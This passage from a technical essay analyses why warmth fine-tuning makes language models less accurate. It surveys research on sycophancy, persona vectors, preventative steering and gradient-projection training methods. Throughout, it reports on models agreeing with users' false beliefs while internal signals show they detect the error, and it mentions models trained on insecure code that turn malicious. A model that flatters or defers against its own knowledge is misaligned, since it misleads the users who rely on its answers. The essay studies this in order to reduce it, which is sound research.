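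Suppose, for example, that a question has one right and one wrong answer, and that a model's log-odds of answering correctly are 3 when the user states no opinion. When the user says which answer they believe, the log-odds shift by 2 toward that answer. Suppose also that warmth training doubles this shift to 4 and changes nothing else.

| User | Log-odds before | Accuracy before | Log-odds after | Accuracy after |
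|---|---|---|---|---|
| States no opinion | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |
| States the wrong answer | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| States the right answer | 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 99.9% |

The trained model gets most questions wrong when the user is mistaken, but does slightly better when the user is right. A loss of knowledge would lower accuracy in all three rows.

### Where the habit might come from

Ibrahim and colleagues drew their hypothesis from research on human conversation, in which people who want to seem warm sometimes avoid contradicting someone who might feel disrespected. The researchers expected accuracy to fall most when a correct answer required contradicting the user.

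Their results fit this only partly. People placate angry friends and comfort sad ones, but anger did not significantly widen the gap between the warm and original models.

Imitation of people is also unlikely to fully explain why models agree with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's "face", or desired self-image, 45 percentage points more often than humans did. Later training must have added to what the models learned from human text, or selected the most accommodating parts of it.

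Some developers release copies of a model from each stage of training, so researchers can check which stage makes it more likely to agree with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that agreement with users' opinions rose between the pretrained and final versions of every model family it studied. In two of them, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the rise came before preference optimization, which added nothing in SmolLM3 and 7.2 points in Tülu 3. Raters who reward agreement are therefore not the main cause of the rise in those two models. The pretrained models had the lowest scores, but some of their replies were malformed, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

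Different kinds of deference may also begin at different times. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that OLMo-2 began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. Pretrained models mostly did not give up a correct answer just because the user challenged it, but this behavior appeared after later training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that later training adjusts a mechanism formed during pretraining, and warns that comparing models before and after later training in a chat format can make the mechanism look new.

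### Heads that respond to false statements

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a model that agrees with a false claim has missed the error or detected it and agreed anyway. The study covered twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the output changed between prompts in which the user was right and prompts in which the user was wrong. In a second measurement, Pandey compared true and false statements that came with no user opinion.

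The heads that responded most were largely the same in both cases. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but it can judge statements about equally well without them.

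The same experiment on two larger models also left accuracy almost unchanged, but one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 50% before and after. Guessing would give that score on true-or-false questions, so the result is not evidence that its knowledge survived. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, silencing the heads no longer had a clear effect. Pandey attributes this to other components in large models that can do the same job.

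The deference account says that the signal of falsehood survives and something else outweighs it, which is not quite the same as silencing the signal. Pandey's comparisons of models before and after further training are closer to what the account describes. Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its rate of sycophancy was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. Both models still shared most of their top 72 heads between the two tasks (57 in the older model and 51 in the newer one).

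Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, is a better parallel to a warm model because its training made it 3.6 times as sycophantic. The correlation between the heads' importance for the two tasks stayed at about 0.85. Training can therefore greatly change how often a model defers, in either direction, without much change in which heads respond to false statements.

Whether such a model "knows" that the user is wrong depends on how much weight one gives to a signal that a classifier can read from it. In three models, a classifier that Pandey trained on the sycophancy prompts also told true statements from false ones fairly well, scoring 0.83 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored only 0.61.

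### Heads that carry the user's opinion

A model also needs some way to pass the user's opinion to the point where it chooses an answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that do this. They argue that the heads Pandey found probably reflect truthfulness instead, because Pandey identified them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones.

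One experiment used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user had stated a wrong answer. The researchers ran the model on each question with and without the user's answer, then copied one component's output from the run without it into the run with it. If the model then answered correctly, that component had helped cause the error.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the response at about layer 12, before the model started retrieving the answer at layer 17. Replacing the output of four early attention heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Mostly the same heads mattered when the questions were free-form trivia and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Asking only "Are you sure?" instead acted through heads that suppressed the model's original answer.

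Chen and colleagues also compared this model with its pretrained version, and the result is close to what the deference account predicts for persona training. Post-training more than doubled the influence of the user's opinion, with the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads rising from 0.051 in the pretrained model to 0.116 in the assistant. The late heads that retrieve answers barely changed, with the ten strongest averaging 0.118 and 0.117 in the two versions.

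Some of that doubling may come from how the researchers picked the heads, since the strongest heads in one model tend to look weaker in another. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the assistant. The two versions also needed different prompts, although they kept the wording of the opinion the same.

Ordinary post-training differs from warmth training, and no published study appears to have traced these heads in a warm model. The experiment would be easy to run because the Oxford study's Llama-8b is this same assistant. If learned deference explains the warm model's errors, warmth training should strengthen the opinion heads and leave the retrieval heads unchanged.

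### Kinds of agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flattery and false agreement come from the same mechanism. If they did, it would be hard to make a model friendlier without also making it less truthful. In one of the paper's examples, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This reply contains both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 6 would be genuine agreement.

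The direction for each behavior was the model's average activations with the behavior minus its average activations without it. In the early layers, genuine and sycophantic agreement had nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, so the model by then represented agreement with true claims differently from agreement with false ones. The direction for praise stayed nearly independent of both throughout the layers.

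Adding one of these directions to the model's activations, a technique called steering, mainly changed the matching behavior. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but barely affected how often it praised users or agreed with true claims. The main tests used simple questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance can't explain the false agreement.

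This suggests that a developer could add friendliness without false agreement. But praise is only one part of warmth, and training examples that combine friendliness with false agreement would still teach both.

Models also differ in how much they separate giving in on facts from giving in on opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which a user pushed back after the model had corrected a false claim or declined to take a side. In Gemma-3-12B, the internal directions for the two kinds of giving in had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B the similarity was −0.11, and a classifier trained on factual cases did only slightly better than chance on opinions (0.61).

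Pandey found the two directions nearly independent in all five models tested, which did not include Gemma-3-12B. Differences in method may also explain part of the disagreement. Pandey measured activations before the model replied, while Baez and colleagues measured them at the end of the reply, when the directions could reflect phrases of surrender common to both kinds of conversation. In any case, a test of agreement on political or philosophical questions, like the one Shi and colleagues gave their warm models, may reveal little about agreement on facts.

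Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered models with directions for general roles. Steering Qwen 3 32B toward a skeptic or judge role made it agree less with users' philosophical opinions, and it still answered all 16 factual probes correctly. Random directions also reduced agreement on this model, so the roles may explain only part of the reduction.

The opposite roles (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator) are more relevant to warmth. If an agreeable manner made a model agree more, steering toward these roles should have increased sycophancy. In Gemma 2 27B, their average effect was close to zero and varied between test runs. Qwen was not a fair test because it already agreed with users 84% of the time. The Gemma result is evidence against the simplest version of the deference account, in which any friendly persona makes a model more deferential.

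### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure and control traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to extract one:

1. Prompt a model to answer questions in a way that shows the trait, and again in a way that shows its opposite. Use another model to discard answers that don't fit.
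2. Run the original model on both sets of answers and average its activations at a chosen layer over all the response tokens.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions extracted early in pretraining, including one for sycophancy, could still steer the finished models. This is further evidence that sycophancy begins before any persona training.

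Fine-tuning can move a model's activations along a vector $v$ that represents a trait. When the training replies show the trait, moving the activations toward $v$ usually helps the model predict those replies, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations points away from $v$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient and therefore pushes the model toward the trait, although it updates the weights and changes the activations only indirectly.

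Grant and colleagues tested whether this push matters by altering it while training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the resulting models for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Push along the "evil" vector during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76 |
| Always toward the trait | 94 |
| Always away from the trait | 9 |
| Removed | 78 |

Reversing the push kept the model from learning most of the malicious trait, but removing the push made no difference, so the model must have been able to learn malice through other directions. The low score after reversal also overstates the benefit, because continued training with the reversed push eventually made the model incoherent.

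### Preventative steering

Preventative steering gets a similar reversal without editing the gradient. During fine-tuning, it adds a multiple of the persona vector to the model's activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

Adding the vector during training supplies the trait, so there is less pressure on the model to learn it from the data. The developer removes the vector after training.

Suppose the training replies are easiest to predict when activation along $v$ is 3, and the model starts at 0. If the weights contribute $a$ and steering adds $\epsilon$, a simple loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + \epsilon - 3)^2$. Without steering, training moves $a$ to 3. With $\epsilon = 3$, the activation is already at 3, so $a$ stays at 0. With $\epsilon = 5$, there is too much of the trait, so training moves $a$ to −2. When steering is then removed, the model has less of the trait than it started with.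 Grant and colleagues saw this reversal in real activations.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested how the method affects a model's knowledge. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering with a hallucination vector returned hallucination to its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector from the trained model as it answered also worked, but reduced accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved MMLU scores, and it caused almost no loss on MMLU when the training data were harmless.

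A stable MMLU score is only weak reassurance here, since most of the warm models in the Oxford study had one too.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering affected refusals. They trained three models on data that made them sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, with increasing amounts of steering. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, without steering and with the strongest steering.

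| Model | Sycophancy vector: none | Sycophancy vector: highest | Hallucination vector: none | Hallucination vector: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector made all three models much safer on this test, probably in part by counteracting damage from the training data. The sycophancy vector had small effects in different directions. Results on other safety tests sometimes differed. On one, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% with the sycophancy vector. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be due to chance.

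The method also did not fully prevent sycophancy. At the highest steering strength, the models still scored 28 to 76 out of 100 for it, although Tang and colleagues had trained them on deliberately sycophantic data. Warm rewrites should contain much less sycophancy, so steering might have less to counteract. None of these experiments trained a model on warm replies or tested it on factual questions from sad or mistaken users.

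### Deference as a source of gradient conflict

Training on examples of warm disagreement should reduce errors that come from learned deference, but it would not be enough if learning a warm style necessarily disturbed the weights that keep answers accurate.

The two explanations can also both be true, as the invented example at the start of this section shows. Let $d$ be the shift caused by the user's opinion. For a mistaken user, the factual loss is

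$$F = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3-d)}}$$

At $d = 2$, the loss for a mistaken user rises by about 0.27 per unit of $d$. For a user who is right, it falls by about 0.007 per unit, and for a user with no opinion it does not change. If imitating warm replies increases $d$, the warmth gradient conflicts with the factual gradient for mistaken users, agrees very slightly with it for correct users, and has no effect when the user gives no opinion. Learned deference could therefore make Premise 3 true for mistaken users.

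The two accounts overlap most if warmth and agreement share a direction inside the model. Training on warm replies could then push activations toward agreement, and the gradients would conflict, even if the replies contained no errors. Cheung and Yang found that warmth and compliance directions overlapped in the original Llama-3.1-8B, which makes this plausible for some models. Learned deference would then cause the gradient conflict, through which persona training turns that deference into new errors.

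Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing gradients from two sets of warm replies to mistaken users, one that corrects them and one that agrees. If only the gradient from the agreeing replies conflicts with the factual gradient, the examples are the problem. If both conflict, better examples may not be enough. A simpler test is to have users state correct beliefs, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not do. A model that had only become more deferential should then answer at least as accurately as the original.

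### Errors with nobody to agree with

Deference explains errors with mistaken users better than it explains errors on plain questions. Errors on plain questions account for most of the gap in the Oxford study. Llama-8b comes closest to the pattern deference would predict, because it lost accuracy with mistaken users but almost none on plain questions. However, it lost more than twice as much with sad users who expressed no belief.

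A broader habit of softening bad news might explain some of these cases. TruthfulQA questions often hint at a popular misconception, so a model could be deferring to a belief it infers from the question. TriviaQA questions give a model much less to defer to, yet the warm models made more errors on them too. Tact is also a poor explanation for the warm GPT-4o's self-contradictory answer about World War II.

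## Projecting gradients and restricting weight changes

Premise 5 is that no available training method avoids the conflict. A direct way to challenge it is to remove the part of each training update that would make factual answers worse. Several methods of this kind have preserved other abilities well, but no published study appears to have tried one on warmth training.

### The projection rule

The basic rule comes from Yu and colleagues, who designed it for training on several tasks at once. If two tasks' gradients conflict, their method removes the conflicting part of each and adds the results. For persona fine-tuning, only the persona gradient needs to change. If $g_P \cdot g_F$ is negative, where $g_P$ is the persona gradient and $g_F$ the factual gradient, the rule replaces $g_P$ with

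$$\tilde{g}_P = g_P - \frac{g_P \cdot g_F}{\|g_F\|^2}\, g_F$$

The projected gradient is orthogonal to $g_F$, so a small enough step leaves the factual loss almost unchanged. If the gradients don't conflict, the rule leaves the persona gradient as it is, which preserves any persona update that also helps with facts.

In the two-parameter example, the factual gradient is zero at the starting point, so the rule does nothing and the first step raises the factual loss as before. At the next point, $(0.1, 0.1)$, the gradients conflict, and the rule changes the descent direction from $(1, 1)$ to about $(-0.02, 0.97)$, which is almost entirely along the flat axis.

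With very small steps from there, the weights follow a curve of constant factual loss and stop near $(0.02, 0.63)$. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions there, so the projection removes the whole warmth gradient. Warmth loss has fallen from 1.62 to 0.91 and can fall no further, so the rule prevents more factual damage but leaves the model only partly warm. For the same reason, a released model could learn no warmth at all under this rule if earlier training had left it at a point where the two gradients were exactly opposed.

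The optimizer can also undo the projection. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. For the projected direction $(-0.02, 0.97)$, this step would lower $x$ and raise $y$ equally, so $x + y$ and therefore the warmth loss would not change. This case is extreme, but it shows why researchers should check the update as well as the gradient.

### From stored examples to protected directions

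Constraining updates in this way predates Yu and colleagues' rule. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained networks on a sequence of tasks and kept a few examples from each. At every step, their method (GEM) recomputes the loss gradient on each old task's examples. If the new update would raise any of those losses, GEM replaces it with the closest update that would not. With a single old task, GEM is equivalent to the projection rule above.

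On 20 tasks of recognizing digits, each with a different rotation angle, GEM averaged 86% accuracy after one pass through the data, compared with 53% for ordinary training. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 points as the network learned later ones, which is possible because GEM only blocks increases in the old losses. But GEM took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for ordinary training, mostly because of the repeated gradient calculations.

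GEM has the same blind spot as the simple rule, since it relies on loss gradients. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, addressed this by storing gradients of the network's outputs instead. Suppose a question has two possible answers and $z$ is the log-odds of the right one. If the model gives that answer with probability $p$, the loss gradient is

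$$\nabla L = -(1 - p)\,\nabla z$$

At $p = 0.999$, the loss gradient is only a thousandth as long as the gradient of $z$. The questions that the model answers correctly with the highest probability therefore contribute almost nothing to an average of loss gradients over many questions, although a weight change could still make the model answer them incorrectly. The output gradient $\nabla z$ doesn't shrink in this way.

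Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores one such gradient for each of a few hundred old examples, then removes the component of every new update that lies in their span. Opposite gradients from different examples can't cancel, because OGD never averages them. However, it blocks changes in both directions along each stored gradient, including changes that would improve the old answers.

Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After training with OGD, the network still recognized 79.5% of the digits from the first version, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training and 93.2% after training on all the versions together. OGD did about as well as A-GEM, a later version of GEM that still uses loss gradients, so the blind spot made little practical difference in this experiment.

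OGD is also hard to apply to large models. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the memory and computation OGD needs grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, storing 200 gradients at two bytes per number would take 3.2 terabytes.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

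Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reduced this cost by protecting only two directions at a time. Their method, OGPSA, is meant to keep safety training from damaging a model's other abilities. It works as follows:

1. Choose a small reference set for each ability to protect. They used 200 examples of helpful replies from a dataset called UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from another called HaluEval.
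2. Every few steps, compute the loss gradient on a batch from each reference set.
3. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $U$, and drop any that are nearly redundant.
4. At every training step, remove the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies in those directions, and update the weights with what remains:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^\top g$$

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, using SFT and then DPO. The table compares OGPSA with ordinary safety training and with a version that mixed in 10,000 general examples. SimpleQA tests recall with short, difficult factual questions, IFEval tests instruction following, and StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks in the table.

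| Model and training | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 1.90 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama, safety training | 0.28 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama, general data mixed in | 4.05 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| Llama, OGPSA | 3.28 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, original | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen, safety training | 0.53 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 95.5 |
| Qwen, general data mixed in | 3.49 | 70.9 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
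| Qwen, OGPSA | 3.03 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 97.1 |

OGPSA recovered most of the performance Qwen had lost on SimpleQA and IFEval during safety training, without making it less safe. Mixing in general data also restored SimpleQA scores, but it made both models much less resistant to jailbreaks. OGPSA's benefit doesn't seem to come simply from changing the model less. When Sun and colleagues averaged the safety-trained Qwen's weights with the original's, its SimpleQA score rose only to 1.62 and its StrongReject score fell to 73.4.

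The SimpleQA results may not measure knowledge. Qwen's drop from 144 correct answers to 23, out of 4,326 questions, is too large to be chance, but both models had just trained on thousands of refusals and may have started declining questions they could answer. Llama's score supports this explanation, because it ended up well above the original model's, and a projection can't add facts that a model never learned. If so, OGPSA mainly preserved the models' willingness to answer. That would still be relevant to warmth, because many of the warm models' errors also seem to involve knowledge they had but did not use.

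OGPSA preserved more factual accuracy when it refreshed its directions during training. With SFT alone, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 0.79 without projection, 1.02 when OGPSA used only the gradients from the start of training, and 3.61 when it recomputed the reference gradients every 30 steps. DPO gave a similar result. The slope at the starting point therefore explains little of this damage, which is evidence against a version of premises 3 and 4 in which the initial conflict causes most of the harm. The result better fits the two-parameter example, where the conflict appears only after training has begun to raise the factual loss. OGPSA can respond to such a conflict once it appears, but it would do nothing on the first step if training started at an exact minimum.

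Sun and colleagues report no error bars, and one of the Qwen model's helpfulness scores is 89.97 in one table and 87.07 in another, so small differences between methods mean little. They leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and over 4 hours with general data mixed in.

### Avoiding sharp directions

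Another way around the blind spot is to prevent weight changes along the directions in which the factual loss curves most sharply, whether or not it has a slope along them. In the two-parameter example, this means keeping $x$ fixed. Training then goes straight from the origin to $(0, 2)$, where the model is fully warm. The factual loss there is 0.2, compared with 2.05 after ordinary training and a minimum of 0.195 for a fully warm model.

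*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models. Before training, CrispEdit estimates the curvature of the loss on a sample of ordinary text, then removes the high-curvature part of every update during training. The full curvature matrix for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, so CrispEdit approximates it with two matrices that have about 34 million entries in total.

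The researchers compared CrispEdit with ordinary fine-tuning by teaching Llama-3-8B 3,000 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model 46.8% of them and lowered its GSM8K score from 73.5% to 50.0%. CrispEdit taught it 80.5% and left it with a GSM8K score of 76.0%. The model's TruthfulQA score, originally 50.7%, was 50.5% after CrispEdit, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by only 2 points. Training took about four minutes with either method, and a sample of only 100 texts was enough for CrispEdit to protect the model's abilities.

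This is strong evidence that a model can learn new material with little damage when training avoids sharp directions. But the new material consisted of facts, whereas a persona changes nearly every reply. CrispEdit also leaves out the slope of the old loss so that it can work on models that aren't at a minimum. If the factual loss has a slope at the start of persona training, an update could avoid every sharp direction and still raise the loss. OGPSA accounts for the slope and CrispEdit for the curvature, so a persona experiment might need both.

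### Restricting LoRA updates

A cheaper approach uses no factual data at all. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and a singular value decomposition ranks them from strongest to weakest. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, assume that the strongest directions hold a model's essential knowledge and keep LoRA from changing them. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ strongest output and input directions, the correction becomes

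$$\Delta W = (I - U_k U_k^\top)\, BA\, (I - V_k V_k^\top)$$

Xiong and Xie prove that this leaves the $k$ strongest directions and their strengths unchanged. The model's answers may still change, because they also depend on the remaining directions, which accounted for most of the sensitivity in the layer that *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* examined.

They tested the method with $k$ set to 16 and 128. The table shows LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on tests unrelated to its training. MiLoRA, an earlier method, starts the correction in the weakest directions but does not force it to stay there.

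| Training data | Test | LoRA | MiLoRA | OPLoRA, $k=16$ | OPLoRA, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | MathQA | 29.1 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Common sense | MBPP (programming) | 20.2 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Common sense | RACE (reading) | 43.1 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| Mathematics | ARC-easy (science) | 62.2 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Mathematics | ARC-challenge (science) | 41.4 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 42.2 |
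| Mathematics | SIQA (social situations) | 45.3 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.5 |

After training on common sense, protecting 16 directions made no difference, and protecting 128 added less than a point on each test. The only large gain was 5 points on ARC-easy, and MiLoRA gained nearly as much without the projection. Xiong and Xie give no scores for the original model, so we don't know how much accuracy there was to recover. None of the tests measured recall of facts. The method adds only about an hour to a five-hour run, but these results give little reason to expect it to protect a warm model's accuracy.

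O-LoRA, a related method, keeps the LoRA updates for each new task orthogonal to those for earlier tasks. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, found no significant benefit from it when an image model learned ten sets of image categories in turn. Forgetting averaged 13.5% with ordinary LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA ($p = 0.73$). Steele attributes this to the tasks' updates already being close to orthogonal, which left the method little to correct.

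That explanation is too strong, because the average angle was only about 60 degrees. O-LoRA raised it only from 1.05 to 1.06 radians, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen if the updates were orthogonal. With five runs per method, it could also have missed a 3-point reduction. Steele's other results are harder to reconcile with the case for projection. In his fitted formula, forgetting increases as the angle between tasks approaches 90 degrees. He attributes this to more varied tasks also being easier to forget. He also tried a second projection method, InfLoRA, but it ran out of memory.

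Giving each task its own LoRA correction completely prevented forgetting, because later training didn't change the earlier corrections. A developer could similarly switch off a warmth correction for factual questions. The model would then answer those questions less warmly, but a sad user who asks one needs a reply that is both warm and correct.

### Projection on persona data

The closest experiment to a persona test removes an unwanted persona while the model learns a task, rather than adding one. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method, called GRASP. It first fine-tunes a model with ordinary LoRA and finds the strongest direction in each matrix's weight change. It then discards that model and trains again from the beginning, removing the gradient's component along those directions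 at every step.

One test of GRASP used a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious replies in unrelated conversations. Ordinary training produced misaligned replies to 4.0% of general questions, not counting incoherent replies, and GRASP reduced this to zero. With GRASP, the model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training. In another test, a small model learned from financial advice written mostly by right-leaning Reddit users. GRASP cut its drift to the right on unrelated political topics by more than half.

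The researchers also checked whether the optimizer had undone the projection. In one model, the share of the weight change along the blocked directions was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary training, so this problem seems manageable in practice.

These results make it plausible that projection can separate a persona from other things a model learns. However, GRASP would probably need modification to work on warm replies. It relies on the unwanted trait being the strongest pattern in the training data, with the wanted task spread over many weaker ones. In warmth training, the strongest shared pattern is probably the warmth, so GRASP would remove the persona and leave the errors.

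Blocking a single direction may also fail if the model can learn the trait through others. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead chose the direction by comparing labeled examples of good and bad behavior, misaligned replies (now including incoherent ones) fell from 59.1% to 1.0% after one pass through the data but rose to 9.8% after two. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also concludes that a misalignment persona occupies several directions in Qwen2.5-32B. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports that using several directions controls personas more strongly than using one, although its method changes activations while the model is answering, not gradients during training. If deference to users also has several directions, protecting accuracy would require blocking all of them or continually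 updating the blocked ones, as OGPSA does.

### A reference set for warmth training

OGPSA is the easiest of these methods to adapt because a developer only has to replace the reference data, but the results depend on which data they choose. In Sun and colleagues' SFT experiments, the helpfulness examples alone raised Qwen's SimpleQA score only from 0.79 to 1.16, while the truthfulness examples raised it to 3.70. Using 200 math problems from GSM8K raised it to 3.44, even though they contain none of the facts that SimpleQA tests. The math problems and the truthfulness examples both have definite correct answers, so they may have protected the model's tendency to give such answers.

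For warmth, the reference set should therefore contain the situations in which warm models stop giving correct answers, but it needn't cover every fact. The prompts from Ibrahim and colleagues provide a template. They present each question in nine versions (plain, or with an added mood, relationship or level of stakes), each with and without a false belief. The emotional questions in EMOFACT, from Shi and colleagues, would cover only part of this, because the users in them don't state false beliefs about facts. The table gives an invented example of each type of message that seems most important.

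| User | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | "Do antibiotics cure flu?" | Mistral-Small lost 15 points on plain questions |
| Sad | "I've had an awful week. Do antibiotics cure flu?" | Qwen-32b lost 21 points with sad users |
| Mistaken | "Do antibiotics cure flu? I think they do." | All five warm models lost accuracy with mistaken users |
| Sad and mistaken | "I've had an awful week. Do antibiotics cure flu? I think they do." | The largest loss, 27.5 points, was with these users |
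| Correct | "Do antibiotics cure flu? I don't think they do." | Without such users, the set might protect a habit of contradicting people |

Each type should have its own gradient, so that plain questions don't hide a conflict that occurs only when the user is mistaken. The set could still be fairly small, since OGPSA worked about as well on SimpleQA with 50 examples per direction as with 200. Storing five directions for a model with 8 billion weights would take 80 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or much less if the developer trained only a LoRA correction.

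The tone of the reference answers matters as much as the questions. Suppose one weight controls tone and another controls accuracy, and the warmth gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so that training changes only the tone. If the reference answers are correct but cold, their gradient might be $(1, -1)$, because a colder tone and greater accuracy would both make them more likely. The two gradients would then conflict, and the projection rule would change the warmth gradient to $(-0.5, -0.5)$, halving the progress on warmth even though the original update would not have affected accuracy.

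One solution is to compare a warm, correct answer with a warm, wrong one, so that the tone largely cancels out and the gradient becomes roughly $(0, -1)$. For DPO, Sun and colleagues similarly put the correct and hallucinated answers in the same format so that the model couldn't tell them apart by format alone.

Even with a well-chosen set, OGPSA preserves the original model's behavior, including any errors it already makes with mistaken users. A rule like GEM's would allow improvement but wouldn't cause it. Adding the warm, correct reference answers to the training data might do more and would be much simpler. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, extra general data weakened the safety training, but warm reference answers would not dilute a warm persona in the same way.

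A good experiment would therefore compare projection with ordinary training on the same reference examples. It should also include a version that removes randomly chosen directions, to check whether the factual directions matter. If only projection against the factual gradients kept a warm model accurate with sad and mistaken users, that would be good evidence for premise 4 and would refute premise 5. If ordinary training on the reference examples worked just as well, premise 5 would still be false, but the result would not show whether gradient conflict or learned deference had caused the errors.

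## Whether the trade-off is a fixed Pareto front

Premise 5 is that no available training method escapes the conflict between warmth and accuracy. An accuracy loss after warmth training supports this premise only if no other method could have made the model equally warm with fewer errors. The best possible compromises between the two goals form their Pareto front. Only a model off the front can improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

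### What it takes to be on the front

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give the standard definitions. Let $\Theta$ be the set of models that a developer could produce, and let $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ be the losses for the different goals. Model $\theta$ dominates model $\theta'$ if

$$f_i(\theta) \le f_i(\theta') \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(\theta) < f_j(\theta') \text{ for at least one } j$$

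A model is Pareto optimal if no other model in $\Theta$ dominates it. The front therefore depends on which models $\Theta$ contains, which depends on the starting model, the data and the training methods. A new dataset or method can add models that dominate models on the old front.

A model is Pareto critical if no small change to its weights would lower all the losses at once. With two losses, this happens only when their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one gradient is zero. If the gradients conflict only partially, the developer can scale them to equal length and take a small joint step that lowers both losses. The strongest conflict in the SafeGrad experiments had a cosine of −0.16, far from the −1 of exactly opposite gradients. A partial conflict is therefore evidence that a model is not on the Pareto front for those two losses.

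In the two-parameter example, the factual and warmth gradients are exactly opposed along the line $y = 40x$, from the original model to the least damaging fully warm one. With $t = x + y$, the front is

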